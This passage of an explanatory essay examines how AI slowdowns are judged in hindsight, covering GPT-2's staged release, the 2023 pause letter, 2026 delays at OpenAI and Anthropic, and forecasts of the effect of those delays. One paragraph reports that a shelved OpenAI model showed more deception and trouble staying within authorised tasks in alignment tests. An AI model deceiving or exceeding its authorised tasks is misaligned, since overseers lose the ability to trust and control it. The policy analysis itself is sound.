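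Because OpenAI eventually released the model, people could see that little happened without the precaution. People can never check this after a successful permanent ban. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the versions already available, and the full model caused no flood of fake news. Machine-written spam, the kind of harm OpenAI had warned about, did become a nuisance, but later than OpenAI expected and with much better models.

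The false alarm over GPT-2 did not ruin all later precautions at AI companies, though their staff remember it well. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners, as the AI Policy Institute recounts. Anthropic's Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 paper at OpenAI. But the people making these decisions already worry about AI, and a sceptical legislator might well draw a harsher lesson from GPT-2.

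### The pause that nobody took

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It warned that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No major company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company that July.

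Nobody stopped, so nobody bore any burden, and no catastrophe followed. The letter is therefore not a test of the preparedness paradox, which requires an effective precaution. It does help show whether people stop listening to those who warn of a disaster when the disaster doesn't come.

In the earlier worked example, an observer who saw no harm after no action was taken lowered the chance that the threat was real from 50% to 9%, but only because a real threat would do harm nine times out of ten. The letter gave no date for a catastrophe and was mostly about systems that did not yet exist. If a real danger had a 95% chance of causing no harm in 2023, the same observer should lower the chance only from 50% to 49%. People who say that the letter "cried wolf" are treating a request for caution as a prediction that disaster would strike within six months.

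The public doesn't seem to have punished the people who signed. About 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause at the time, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper arguing that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. With more neutral wording, the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% against. Two years later, Verasight found 67% support on a different question, which doesn't prove that support rose but gives no sign that it collapsed.

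Experts and governments also continued to take AI risks seriously at first, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes. Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most capable systems. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. The letter may not have caused any of this, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

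Governments' attitudes to AI safety changed in early 2025. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Two quiet years may have made this change easier, but so did a new American president who wanted fewer rules. By September 2026, several heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

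Warnings with dates, such as Amodei's about a swarm of agents, are riskier for the person who makes them. If AI systems plainly cannot take over the internet in late 2027, critics will have a fairer complaint about his warning than they ever had about the letter.

### The delays of 2026

Shares around the world dipped on a Monday in September 2026 after four leading American AI companies endorsed a slowdown over the weekend, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). No one had slowed down yet, so the dip gives some support to the view that investors scare easily, though it was far from an AI winter.

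Most of the critics whom Olson describes distrusted the companies, rather than complaining about lost growth or medicine. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the push for oversight "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but noted that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a co-ordinated slowdown. If the companies start a pause, people may therefore suspect them of profiting from it, a weakness that lockdowns did not have.

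Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited a matter of weeks for an upgrade and used their existing models in the meantime. OpenAI lost any revenue the shelved model would have earned.

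This decision is easier to defend in hindsight than most precautions because OpenAI's tests had found a problem before it acted, so people don't have to imagine an invisible threat to understand the delay. But outsiders depend largely on the company's own account of the tests, and the delay held up a product, not the research behind it.

On 30 November Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.) He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic and its investors bear the cost, and customers can keep using the current models. Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he calls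 "both infeasible and undesirable".

The delay is too recent to know how the public will remember it. In an early response from people who worry about AI, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough".

### How six weeks became two or three days

Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that took the rare step of publishing an estimate of the delay's effect within a day of the announcement. The group calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

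The forecasters use a computer model of AI progress in which AI systems gradually take over the research that improves AI. They compare when AI would reach a given level of ability with and without a company taking a precaution. Many inputs are uncertain, so the answers cover a wide range, and the group reports the middle one.

At that rate, Anthropic has to delay pretraining by two to three weeks to gain a single day. This is probably mainly because the company is delaying only one large training run while the rest of its research continues. Its researchers can keep testing better methods in small experiments. When the large run starts in January, they can use what they have learned, so the model should be better than one started in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

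The group expects much more from what Amodei calls a waiting period, during which a company doesn't use a new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic has said it will try this for 14 days with each new frontier model, and Amodei recommends a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For waits of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. For these longer delays, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

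A waiting period slows AI more than postponing a single training run because it applies to every new model. Each model is used in research later, so the next one arrives later too, and the delays add up.

This tiny estimate depends on the assumption that Anthropic's researchers keep working through the delay. Flaxman and colleagues' huge estimate of lives saved also depended on an assumption about behaviour, but this one is sounder because Anthropic has said its researchers will keep working. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

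The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown, so a finding that a small voluntary delay achieves little suits its argument. The figure also leaves out the purpose Amodei gave. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its models harder to steal, that benefit does not depend on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

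Still, the estimate should discourage exaggeration later. If the next few years pass without a catastrophe, Anthropic can't plausibly credit a delay of two or three days, and critics can't plausibly say it held back medicine by much.

### Features that might help a slowdown survive hindsight

A government or company that wants people to judge a slowdown fairly afterwards could design it with certain features from the start. The 2026 delays had only some of these features. Nobody has tested them on an AI slowdown, so most of the evidence comes from the pandemic.

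| Feature | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stated end condition | Partly: the model had to meet internal standards | No, only a minimum length |
| Review date | None known | Roughly, since January is the earliest restart |
| Forecast recorded beforehand | None known | Only by outsiders, a day after the announcement |
| Published costs | None known | None known |
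| Compensation | None known | None known |
| Narrow scope | Yes, one model | Yes, one training run |

The case for giving a slowdown an end condition is fairly strong, given how often American critics of COVID-19 policies complained about how long the policies lasted. But it must be possible to meet the condition. Pollsters find wide support for a pause "until safety is proven", but no researcher can prove that a system will never do harm, and the phrase doesn't specify who decides. People surveyed by Bryson Gillette most wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and ranked AI companies fourth. In both 2026 delays, the company decided for itself. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which is a real condition, though "improve" is vague.

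A review date is easy to set and makes the people in charge justify the measure again, as Hallett's proposed time limits on emergency powers would. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it promised to discuss its strategy publicly in six months, and in August it published a follow-up on what it had learned. The follow-up didn't stop the mockery, but it made it harder to accuse the company of keeping the model secret indefinitely.

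Forecasts have the best experimental support, from studies of hindsight bias and of people's memories of the pandemic. A dated forecast doesn't change when its author's memory does, and it helps critics as much as supporters, as one helped Quiggin over Y2K. The most useful forecast from Anthropic would give the chance of a serious failure with and without the extra six weeks, and what the company expected to have fixed by January.

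Publishing the costs of COVID-19 precautions might have prevented some of the anger over them, since Australia's inquiry partly blamed poor explanations for the loss of trust. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has at least said openly that AI safety measures have "significant costs" and that "pacing will be well worth this cost", according to ABC News. A figure would be better. Opponents could easily attack it while the benefit remains a guess, but without one they would probably produce their own, larger number.

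There is little evidence that compensation reduces backlash. The United States spent heavily on pandemic relief and still had a fierce backlash, though nobody knows how much worse it would have been without the money. Much of what people resented, such as a year out of school, was also hard to repay in cash. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders have little claim to compensation for a choice their own companies made. Building workers who lost their jobs in a halt to data-centre construction would have a much stronger claim. In AI Policy Institute polling, voters preferred a ban to an unregulated local data centre by 57% to 21%, but they preferred a data centre with safety rules and job protections, such as retraining, to a ban by 47% to 38%. Because that option combined several safeguards, it is unclear how much the help for workers contributed.

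Keeping a slowdown narrow would probably do the most to prevent a backlash, judging by the muted response to Y2K repairs and New Zealanders' irritation at pointless rules. But a slowdown too narrow for the public to notice may achieve very little, as Anthropic's two or three days suggest. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days looks like a better tradeoff. It would gain months on the AI Futures Project's figures, and customers could use new models in the meantime because it restricts only AI companies' use of those models in their own research.
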